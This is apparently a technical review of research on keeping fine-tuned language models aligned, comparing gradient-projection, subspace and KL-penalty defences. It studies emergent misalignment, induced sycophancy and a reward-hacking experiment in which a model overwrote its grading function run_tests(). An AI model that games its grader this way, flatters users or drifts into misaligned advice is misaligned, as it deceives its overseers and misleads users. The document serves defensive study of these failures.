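Confining updates to trusted directions is the only one of these designs that needs neither an example of the hack nor a prompt where it might appear. If every projected step stays in the trusted subspace, so does the total change to the weights, and the descent lemma still holds. But the model's outputs can change on any input, and the projection allows movement either way along a trusted direction. Suppose safety training moved a model's weights along (1, 0), and a harmful update is (−3, 4). Confining the update to the trusted direction gives (−3, 0), which keeps all the movement that undoes the safety training.

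*Safe LoRA* (2024) applies this design after training has finished. It takes its trusted directions from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training. The developer trains an adapter without restriction, then projects it onto those directions, but only in layers where the original and projected adapters differ by more than a set threshold. This takes little compute and works on existing adapters. However, the descent lemma applies to small steps along a gradient, so it can't be used to predict how well the model will perform the task after one large correction at the end.

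### A direct test on two small models

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, July 2025) compared seven ways of using a small set of alignment data to stop a model from learning more than its developers intended. The methods included gradient projection, O-LoRA, Safe LoRA and a KL penalty. All the training was supervised, so the models imitated fixed answers rather than learning from a reward. The alignment data was less than a quarter the size of the task data and deliberately left out many of the situations where misbehaviour might appear.

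Their gradient projection uses A-GEM's formula. The protected direction is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the alignment data. Unlike A-GEM, their method projects even when the gradients don't conflict, so it also removes movement that would have lowered the alignment loss. The projection is applied before the optimiser computes the update, so Adam could undo part of it.

Azarbal and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the alignment prompts, as SafeGrad does, and add it to the task loss with an adjustable weight. Projection changes only the task's updates, whereas the penalty also pulls the model back after it has drifted.

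In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data. They wanted the model to give bad advice on medical questions and behave well everywhere else. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score below 80 as misaligned because the original model never scored below that.

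The experiment therefore tested whether a method could contain a behaviour rather than block it. The training data taught the model to give harmful medical advice, and the model did well on the task by giving it. Blocking a reward hack would mean preventing the model from learning what its training reinforces.

Mixing the alignment examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, offered the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the plot, and O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off. They do not single out gradient projection as a success or a failure, but it did not match the KL penalty or Direct Preference Optimization.

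The gap between the KL penalty and simple mixing is surprising, since both used the same prompts. Azarbal and colleagues point out that the example answers did not come from Qwen, so a model trained on them learns the patterns of that dataset. Some of the answers were also only better than a worse alternative, and not especially aligned themselves. The KL penalty does not use the example answers, and instead trains the model to keep responding as it did before. Gradient projection probably shares some of mixing's weakness, because its protected direction comes from the loss on those same answers and may partly reflect their style.

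Projection worked best in the second experiment. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the data contained no examples of correcting a user. The model got better at mathematics, including remainder problems, which were not in the data. But it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

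The alignment data consisted of conversations in which the assistant corrected a false claim about a capital city. With this data, gradient projection "occupied the most desirable position on the graph". The KL penalty and a penalty on changes to the model's activations also looked promising. Methods with an adjustable strength produced curves, while projection produced a single point. It had no obvious setting to tune, so its good position did not come from choosing the best of several settings afterwards. But the confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, even for plain training, so projection's lead over the KL penalty could be chance.

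Azarbal and colleagues conclude that, overall, a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods. This conclusion fits the medical experiment better than the sycophancy experiment, because the medical results varied little between runs. They also warn that anyone who inspected either dataset could have guessed what might go wrong. Subtler flaws, which are common in reward hacking, might be harder to guard against.

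### Protection depends on what the data covers

In the sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues also varied the topic of the alignment data. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic. Corrections about capital cities could therefore prevent sycophancy on some topics and still leave the model sycophantic on the topic it was trained on.

The projection formula suggests why. If learning to agree with a wrong capital and learning to agree with a wrong divisor changed the weights in the same direction, blocking one would block the other. The less the two directions overlap, the more of the unwanted change remains.

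Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma an artificial task in which it assigned a colour to a point on a plane, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. Once the model had mastered the task, they changed the colours for positive emotions only and trained the model on those examples. It learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

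They then tried to prevent the damage by mixing in examples from one other category. With a single extra word, the model usually learned the right colours for that word and little else. Random strings were an exception, because one string restored much of the accuracy on strings the model had not seen. With five words, the benefits began to spread to other categories. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, and accuracy on them improved slowly even when the extra examples were also negative emotions.

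Protection is weaker when the alignment data is far from the behaviour it should protect, or when that behaviour is close to the new task. The second problem would be severe for reward hacking, since the hack and the honest solution are both responses to the same prompt. The experiment on the artificial task covered only data mixing, though, so projection might behave differently.

### Why Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did badly

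Safe LoRA did so poorly in the sycophancy experiment that Azarbal and colleagues left it off that plot too. They suspect that its trusted directions, which come from the difference between a base model and its instruction-trained version, were wrong for the purpose. Those directions may capture refusal, but instruction training presumably makes a model more sycophantic, so confining updates to them would still allow sycophancy.

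Kaczér and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA on emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-7B and four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

| Training data | No defence | Safe LoRA | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 19.7 | 2.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

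Safe LoRA helped much more on medical advice than on legal advice. On the legal data, it cut misaligned answers by 22% on general questions and by 58% on legal questions, so it reduced what the data taught directly more than the side effect it was supposed to prevent.

The KL penalty was far more effective, but in this study it could stop the model from learning a new task. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data, not to separate alignment data as Azarbal and colleagues did, so it penalised the model for changing its answers on the task it was meant to learn. On an arithmetic task that gave familiar operators new meanings, the model with the KL penalty scored zero at the first level with changed meanings, compared with 30% accuracy for plain fine-tuning and 28.6% for Safe LoRA.

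O-LoRA's failure is more surprising, because it works well on the problem it was designed for, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It freezes each finished adapter, starts a new one for the next task and adds a penalty when the new adapter's directions overlap with those of a frozen one. On the benchmark of five classification tasks, its average accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 43.7% for training one adapter on all the tasks in sequence and 80.0% for training on all the tasks together.

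This penalty still lets old outputs change. If the old adapter adds (1, 0) to a layer's output, the new one can add (0, 5), since the two additions are perpendicular. The method protects the old task's loss to first order only if the old adapter's directions span the gradients that matter to that task. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that they do, which is plausible when the old skill came from training that adapter.

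It is less plausible for alignment. Azarbal and colleagues trained one adapter on the alignment data and another on the task, then penalised overlap between them. But Qwen's good behaviour came from its original training, which shaped all of its weights. The alignment adapter, trained on about 300 examples, may use quite different directions from the ones this behaviour depends on. If so, keeping the task adapter out of the alignment adapter's directions would protect very little.

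Azarbal and colleagues chose O-LoRA because they saw emergent misalignment as a kind of forgetting, in which the model loses its earlier alignment. They still think continual learning has more to offer, but suspect there is "a meaningful difference between preserving alignment and preserving performance on narrow tasks". O-LoRA's failure fits that suspicion, but it is only one method tested on two small models. Gradient projection also comes from continual learning, and it did best in one of their two experiments.

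## Can an unwanted behaviour be isolated as a direction?

Removing a direction from training helps only if the unwanted behaviour depends on that direction and useful learning mostly does not. If useful learning also depends on it, projection removes part of that learning too, in proportion to the squared cosine between the task gradient and the gradient for the unwanted behaviour. Most research on whether such directions exist concerns refusals of harmful requests, for which data is plentiful, and the results conflict. There is much less evidence on reward hacking, and it is mostly negative.

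### Safety directions also carry useful learning

Safe LoRA takes its trusted directions from the weight change that alignment training produced. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether directions found this way are specific to safety, using five open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and ranked the patterns in the difference by size. The output directions of the $k$ largest patterns, each of length one, form the columns of a matrix $U_k$ and span the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and split the resulting weight change, $\Delta$, into two parts:

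$$\Delta = U_k U_k^\top \Delta + (I - U_k U_k^\top)\Delta$$

The first part lies inside the subspace and the second outside it. Adding only one part back to the aligned model shows how much of the new behaviour depends on that part. Any large set of directions will account for some of that behaviour, so Ponkshe and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they picked $k$ patterns at random from the same alignment change, and in the other, they took directions from a matrix of random numbers.

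They first trained separate copies on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. The subspace did not contain a larger share of the change from training on harmful answers than of the change from training on mathematics, as it should have if it were specific to safety. For both changes, the share of squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did with random directions.

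The alignment directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. Harmful training raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, as judged by another model. Keeping only a quarter of the directions gave a score of 2.34 with alignment directions and 1.91 with random ones. Mathematics training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%, and keeping a quarter of the directions gave 24% with alignment directions and 23% with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in the alignment directions, whether good or bad. In this example, though, the gap between alignment and random directions was much larger for harmfulness than for mathematics.

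Their next experiment is closer to what a developer would face. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the weight change. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Targeting the supposed safety subspace was worse than removing random directions, because accuracy fell more sharply while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

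The published tables seem to show results from keeping the chosen directions rather than removing them, because the scores rise with the number of directions. This makes no difference for a random half, since removing one random half leaves another. Each cell below gives mathematics accuracy, then harmfulness.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Whole change | Alignment half only | Random half only |
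|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13%, 2.80 | 37%, 3.60 | 25%, 3.05 | 22%, 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.08 | 25%, 2.15 | 25%, 2.15 |

Neither half contains the mathematics without the harm. But the differences between the last two columns are small, and the tables have no error bars. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept 99% of the directions in Qwen2.5-3B's change, accuracy was 68% to 69% instead of 73%, even though only about 1% of the change was missing. They loaded the models in a low-precision number format, so rounding may be part of the cause. For the fifth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two tables give different accuracies for the same setting, 52% and 55%. The experiment is good evidence against a large, clean separation, but weaker evidence that removing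 alignment directions is worse than removing random ones.

A different set of directions might still be specific to safety, so they also compared the main directions of the different weight changes. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular arrows of length one that span two subspaces, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

This overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. For example, the average is 0.2 for random subspaces of dimensions 10 and 200 in a 1,000-dimensional space.

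The changes from mathematics training and harmful training overlapped most. One would expect alignment and harmful training to share more directions, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. Part of the reason may be that the mathematics and harmful changes both came from short training runs that started from the same aligned weights, whereas alignment training was separate and much longer.

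Similarly, activations from two datasets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. However, subspace overlap can miss a direction that separates two groups perfectly. Suppose the first entry of every activation varies randomly between −10 and 10, while the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The two groups span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1, even though the sign of the second entry always distinguishes them.

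Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing one direction in a model's activations can switch refusals on or off, but they reject the stronger claim that a stable set of directions encodes only safety.

### Methods that do preserve refusals

Other researchers report that safety does occupy a small set of directions. *LSSF* (2026) describes a safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, find that a few directions account for most of the safety gradient, while the gradients of useful tasks spread over many more. They also find that safety and task gradients often conflict, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method, SPF, removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety subspace.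 They report that it recovers nearly all of the original model's safety and maintains task performance.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested a single example more directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained it for ten passes on one refusal of a request for help in bypassing security checks, and compliance fell to 0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%. When they mixed the harmful examples with school mathematics, training on the refusal left Llama's accuracy unchanged at 84.7%. The main directions of the safety gradient pointed almost opposite to the harmful gradients.

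These results show that a small update can restore refusals without hurting task performance. But refusals are unusually uniform, and many begin with nearly the same words, so their gradients should be similar. Reward hacks can differ far more, since ending a program early and overwriting a test file require different code. The update also came after refusals had weakened, and it used an example selected by searching 256 candidates.

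In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use activations instead of gradients. Their method, GuardSpace, collects each layer's inputs on harmful prompts and confines the adapter's effect to the null space of those inputs. It also initialises the adapter from the parts of each weight matrix that contribute least to the model's responses to those prompts. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples and tested the null-space constraint and the initialisation separately.

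| Version | Unsafe answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Null-space projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provides almost all of GuardSpace's protection, and it works better when it covers more harmful prompts. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% with more than about 220. GuardSpace holds everything the model does on harmful prompts roughly fixed, including refusing, so it doesn't have to find where safety lies in the weights. The component that tries to isolate safety-relevant weights contributes little to safety, which is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results.

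Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, combine activations with gradients. They argue that individual weights are the wrong units to protect, because safety depends on combinations of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates:

$$\widetilde W = W U$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly refusal examples use them. WSR-Tune then freezes the 10% of entries in $\widetilde W$ to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. Freezing entry $(i, j)$ fixes how output $i$ responds to input direction $j$, but other outputs' responses to that direction can still change.

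After ordinary training on school mathematics, 20.8% of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded. Freezing the most sensitive 10% of the original weights reduced this to 9.2%, and freezing in the new coordinates reduced it to 6.9%. Accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. So most of the benefit came from choosing which entries to freeze. Changing the coordinates reduced successful attacks by a further 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

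Even that small gain is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also rotated or shuffled the output coordinates at random, which adds no information about safety. Attack success rose from 6.9% to 8.2% with one choice and 8.4% with the other. These changes should hardly matter, but they shifted attack success by more than half of the gain from the safety-based coordinates. A random rotation on the input side, where the information about refusals enters, would be a better control.

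Kim and colleagues also measured how well the frozen entries separate safety from mathematics, using examples not used to choose those entries. In the new coordinates, the frozen entries covered 53.0% of the squared length of activations on safety examples and 35.9% on mathematics, compared with 32.1% and 28.7% in the original coordinates. The new coordinates protect safety more selectively, but a large overlap remains, and the researchers do not claim complete separation.

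### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the subspaces. Ponkshe and colleagues' formula removes output directions, which affects a layer's response to every prompt, including mathematics problems. GuardSpace restricts input directions, so it mainly limits changes on prompts that resemble the stored ones. Like NSPO, this approach works for refusals but would help much less with reward hacking, because the hack and the honest solution are responses to the same prompt.

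But activation-based methods don't always suppress harm better than methods based on weight differences. Kim and colleagues also tested SaLoRA, which, like GuardSpace, confines adapters to a null space built from activations. After mathematics training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 25.9% of the time with plain LoRA, 30.8% with SaLoRA and 8.3% with Safe LoRA, which uses weight differences. Safe LoRA lowered accuracy by about five points. In the GuardSpace experiments, Safe LoRA reduced unsafe answers on the same model from 56.0% to 36.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. On Qwen2-7B, it reduced them from 30.0% to 10.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 points. Directions from weight differences can therefore suppress harm with little effect on the task in one model but damage the task in another.

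The timing of the projection probably matters too. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished weight change, whereas SPF and GuardSpace restrict updates during training. Suppose a task requires two weights to add up to 1, and both start at 0. Ordinary training moves them to (0.5, 0.5), and removing the first direction afterwards leaves (0, 0.5), which adds up to only 0.5. Training that excludes the first direction from the start reaches (0, 1), which meets the requirement. Projecting afterwards can therefore overstate how much useful learning is lost. It can also overstate the protection, because harmful training that is restricted from the start could likewise use the remaining directions.

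The researchers also set different standards for success. A defence can preserve refusals without finding a unique safety subspace, as GuardSpace does. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, arguing that if a model has a true safety region, different sets of harmful prompts should all lead to it. They used each of ten datasets to select the weights most important for safety, then divided the number of weights found in all ten selections by the number found in at least one.

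On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this overlap was 0.29 to 0.42 when weights were scored by their effect on the loss, and 0.57 to 0.72 when they were scored by their effect on a layer's output. Excluding weights that also mattered for harmless instructions reduced these figures to 0.17 to 0.24 and 0.27 to 0.35, respectively. Much of the overlap was therefore not specific to safety. Scores that use a layer's activations also gave more repeatable results.

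A safety region could exist despite the low overlaps, because a weight drops out of the shared set if even one dataset misses it. If each of the ten datasets recovered a random 90% of one true region and selected nothing else, the overlap across all ten would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The angle between two directions can suggest which ones to try removing, but only a test of the model's behaviour can establish whether removing one is selective. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) reports tests on LlavaGuard, a model that flags unsafe images. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to the average harmless activation suppressed the targeted unsafe category and preserved results on harmless inputs. Removing one with a cosine of 0.13 suppressed the same category but ruined results on harmless inputs.

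### Looking for a reward-hacking direction

A small experiment in 2026 looked for a reward-hacking direction in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The model trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole. The model could replace `run_tests()`, the function that graded its answers, with its own version.

The experimenter wrote about 20 pairs of answers, one honest and one a hack, and averaged the differences between the activations they produced:

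$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{hack}} - h_{\text{honest}})$$

Researchers call such a direction a steering vector because adding it to a model's activations can change the model's behaviour. The experiment used it to sort training examples for gradient routing, which sends the updates from suspected hacks to a separate adapter that developers can delete. It did not test projection, but projection also needs a direction that distinguishes hacks from honest work.

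Without routing, the model hacked 32.3% of the time in the final test. The steering vector reduced this to zero, but so did a placebo direction built in the same way from text about vampires and werewolves. A random direction reduced it to 9.4%. With only 32 test prompts, the difference between 9.4% and zero is about three prompts.

The placebo exposed a flaw in the set-up. To save time, the experimenter had added four ready-made hacks, but no ready-made honest solutions, to each batch for the first 30 steps. The model wrote the other 28 or so answers in each of these batches. A direction could therefore separate most hacks from the other answers based on whether the model had written them, without representing anything about cheating.

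In the corrected set-up, the model wrote every answer. The experimenter scored each direction by how well it identified hacks among answers that had not helped to build it. If $P$ is the share of flagged answers that really are hacks and $R$ is the share of hacks that the direction flags, the score is

$$F = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and penalises false alarms more heavily than missed hacks. The table compares directions from the placebo, hand-written pairs, model-written pairs and the true labels.

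| Source of the direction | Placebo | Hand-written | Model-written | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Residual stream | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Between the adapter's two matrices | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The gradient results matter most for projection. The gradient direction from hand-written pairs did worse than the placebo, and the one from model-written pairs did only slightly better. Even the direction that used the true labels reached only 0.57. The placebo comparison is needed because a detector that can't tell hacks from other answers can still score well above zero. If a third of the answers were hacks, for example, flagging every answer would score 0.38.

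Model-written pairs gave a better direction than the labels did at both places in the adapter, though, so the label-based direction is not an upper limit. It came from a simple statistical formula, and a better method of fitting might find a more accurate direction. Projection also needs less precision than sorting, since a direction too faint to classify one answer may still matter when many similar updates add up. This experiment did not test that possibility.

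### Why random directions are not enough

Blocking a random direction as a control shows how much of an effect comes from blocking any direction. This control is often too easy to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 100 others. If a researcher averages the activations for each of two sets of 20 unrelated texts and subtracts one average from the other, about half of the difference's squared length will lie along the dominant direction. For a random direction, the expected share is about 1%.

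Almost any comparison between two small sets of texts can therefore produce a direction that strongly affects the model. A placebo made in the same way, with the same number of examples, controls for this. For GuardSpace, the placebo would be a projector built from harmless prompts. For a projection against reward hacking, it would be the same number of directions taken from an unrelated contrast. The test would compare the two projections on how much the model hacks and how well it learns the task.

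A reversed direction is another useful control, as the last part of the Qwen experiment illustrates. Instead of sorting examples, the experimenter started two adapters at opposite points along the hack-minus-honest direction and trained them together, hoping that hacking would develop mainly in the adapter that started on the hack side. With both adapters active, the model hacked 52.9% of the time. Resetting the hack-side adapter to its starting point reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems honestly.

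When the experimenter reversed the signs, the final model hacked about 22% of the time and solved 15% of the problems. If the direction had worked as intended, reversing it should have made the result much worse, but hacking with the original and reversed signs differed by less than one prompt out of 32. Most of the improvement may therefore come from resetting half of the trained weights, regardless of which half. The runs lasted only 30 steps, with about 32 answers per step, so a larger experiment could still show that the direction has a real effect.

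## Should the direction be removed from gradients or activations?

A developer who has found a direction linked to misbehaviour can project it out of either the weight gradient or the activations during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf tried both on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and only activation projection prevented broad misalignment.

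### Finding the subspace before fine-tuning

Researchers usually look for a misalignment direction by comparing a model before and after bad training. Nadaf used only the original model. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. The answer was identical in both passes, so the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the writer, not the content of the answer.

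Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four directions that best described the differences in each field. The fields' subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces built from contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across fields, at 0.80. But the shared style subspace captured only about 18% of the shared persona subspace, so the persona directions are mostly not about style.

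To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Nadaf added the main one to the original model's activations. As its strength increased, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while a random direction of the same length produced none. The direction can therefore cause misalignment, but the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning has to use it.

### Removing it from activations

Nadaf then trained LoRA adapters on risky financial advice. For the activation experiment, he built a separate set of up to four directions at each of three middle layers. If these directions are the columns of $Q$, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, the projection replaces the residual stream $h$ at every token with

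$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results measure what the weights had learned. After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned. Training with the projection produced no misaligned answers among 2,100 from three runs. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead left the rate at 27.5%.

Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspace carried far less of the activations, so a better-matched control might have had a larger effect. He did rule out the possibility that the projection works by disrupting the model's usual assistant character. The persona directions partly overlap with a known direction for that character, but the misalignment rate stayed at zero when he removed the overlap from the projection.

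A more serious problem is that the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour. The share of finance questions on which it gave the kind of bad advice it was trained on fell from 90.2% to 0%. That loss does little harm in itself, but the projection might also block useful learning. The experiment can't show whether it does, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment score as the broad misbehaviour. A model trained on harmless data under the projection scored 100% on its own task, but any well-behaved model would get that score, whether or not it had learned the task. Nadaf therefore concludes only that broad misalignment did not form.

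Timing mattered as well. Applying the projection to an already misaligned model while it generated answers reduced misalignment only from 27.9% to 17.7%.

### Removing it from the weight gradient

For the gradient version, Nadaf trained adapters only on the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, one in the attention part of each layer and one in the feed-forward part. In a LoRA adapter's change to a matrix, $BA$, the columns of $B$ determine which residual directions it can write along. He combined the persona directions from the three layers into a matrix $U$ with 12 columns and filtered every gradient of $B$:

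$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\nabla B$$

With the filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, and without it, 26.7% were. The model learned the narrow behaviour about equally well in both cases (81.9% and 80.1%).

The activation experiments trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiments on two, so the fairest comparison is between each run and its own control. The optimiser's rescaling could also restore some of the movement that the projection blocked. All of this evidence comes from one model.

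Nadaf also tested the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient inside the 12 directions. The resulting model gave 11.5% misaligned answers and showed the narrow behaviour 50.7% of the time. Training can therefore produce misalignment through these directions when updates are confined to them, but the directions aren't necessary for misalignment to develop.

### How a blocked direction can still fill up

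A filter on weight updates doesn't stop activations from moving along the blocked direction, because the layer's existing weights can still write there. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes into the residual stream, $a$ its input and $u$ the blocked direction. Training changes the matrix by $\Delta$, and the filter ensures that $u^\top\Delta = 0$. Suppose that training also changes earlier layers, which shifts the input by $d$. The amount the layer now writes along $u$ is

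$$
\begin{aligned}
u^\top (W + \Delta)(a + d) &= u^\top W a + u^\top W d + u^\top \Delta (a + d) \\
&= u^\top W a + u^\top W d
\end{aligned}
$$

If earlier layers change the layer's input by $d$, its output along $u$ changes by $u^\top W d$, and the filter can't control this. Suppose the weights that write along $u$ are (1, 2) and the input is (1, 0), so the layer writes 1. If earlier layers change the input to (1, 0.5), the layer writes 2, even though its weights have not changed.

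Training can also encourage this change. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to its input is $W^\top\delta$, and the part that comes through the blocked direction is $(u^\top\delta)\,W^\top u$. When a larger output along $u$ would lower the loss, this term pushes the input along $W^\top u$, which is (1, 2) in the example. Activation projection prevents this by removing the direction from the residual stream, regardless of which weights produced it, and from the gradient passed back to earlier layers.

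Nadaf's explanation is instead that directions found in activations barely overlap with the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. He did not test this properly. The original overlap measurement came from an earlier version of the experiment and has no error estimate or recorded sample size. But another of his measurements supports his explanation. In three published models that had become misaligned, the persona directions accounted for about 0.3% of the weight change. If that figure refers to squared length, it is close to the 0.23% expected for 12 random directions out of 5,120.

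The two explanations are compatible. Low overlap would explain why the filter removed so little of the update, and the derivation shows how activations could still move along directions in which the update has only a small component.

Another experiment shows that other weights can fill a cleared subspace. Nadaf edited the original model so that the writing matrices in the three middle layers couldn't write along the persona directions. When he repeated the extraction, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared, presumably because layers he had not edited were still writing there. But this edit involved no training, so it doesn't prove that the gradient filter failed for the same reason.

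### Using directions from real weight updates

If the problem is low overlap, a developer could block directions that fine-tuning actually uses. Nadaf built an eight-direction subspace from the weight changes of the three misaligned models. An ordinary fine-tune put 17.1% of its update in this subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Filtering the gradient successfully blocked these directions, cutting the share to 0.08%.

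The effect on behaviour was small, with misaligned answers falling from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf also measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. This difference fell by 0.54 with the filter and by 0.15 with a random subspace of the same size. When he treated each prompt as one observation, the evidence for an effect was borderline (p = 0.052).

The filter also made the model less able to write harmful or villainous text on request. On a similar log-probability measure for these requests, the model's score fell from 9.3 to 3.5 with the filter, but was 9.6 with the random subspace. Both measures fall if the model just assigns a lower probability to harmful text, so we can't tell from them whether the filter targeted misalignment. Nadaf ran this experiment once, at one strength.

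GRASP, the gradient projection method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, did much better. On a 32-billion-weight coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, it removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance gained from fine-tuning. GRASP takes its directions from an unprotected run on the same data. It also filters every matrix that has an adapter, including those in earlier layers, and this may leave training fewer ways to strengthen a blocked direction. The studies used different models and data, so the choice of directions may not be the only reason GRASP did better, but its results show that gradient projection can work.

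Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object to removing directions from activations, because they want to prevent new reliance on a representation without deleting it. A model may need that representation for legitimate parts of a task. For example, a model learning to detect malicious code probably needs to represent malice. Switching the projection off after training restores the representation, but the model still had to learn the task without it.

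### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The method requires a model that has already become misaligned. Candidate directions come from comparing that model's activations with the original's, using either principal components or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. A person chooses which directions to remove, and the original model is then trained again with those directions projected out of its activations. As in Nadaf's experiment, the model is tested without the projection.

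In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that misalignment from insecure code fell about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using principal components, and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. A person has to choose which components to remove. Nadaf notes that removing the leading ones without interpreting them also prevented misalignment but destroyed the intended task. He adds that mixing 100 harmless examples into the training data worked as well, so the method is most useful when a developer can't change the data.

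Drake and Eberstadt tested a simpler version with one direction, the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They trained a LoRA adapter on insecure code, using the general 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control and 27.8% after plain training. Drake and Eberstadt say the model kept the narrow skill, because its rate was close to the random control's. But if all three figures are comparable, the model lost most of what it had learned when either direction was removed.

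The direction may also need to match the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a model trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when its own misalignment direction was removed, but more misaligned when the removed direction came from a copy trained on insecure code. But Nadaf's subspace, which came from the original model, prevented misalignment from both financial advice and extreme-sports advice.

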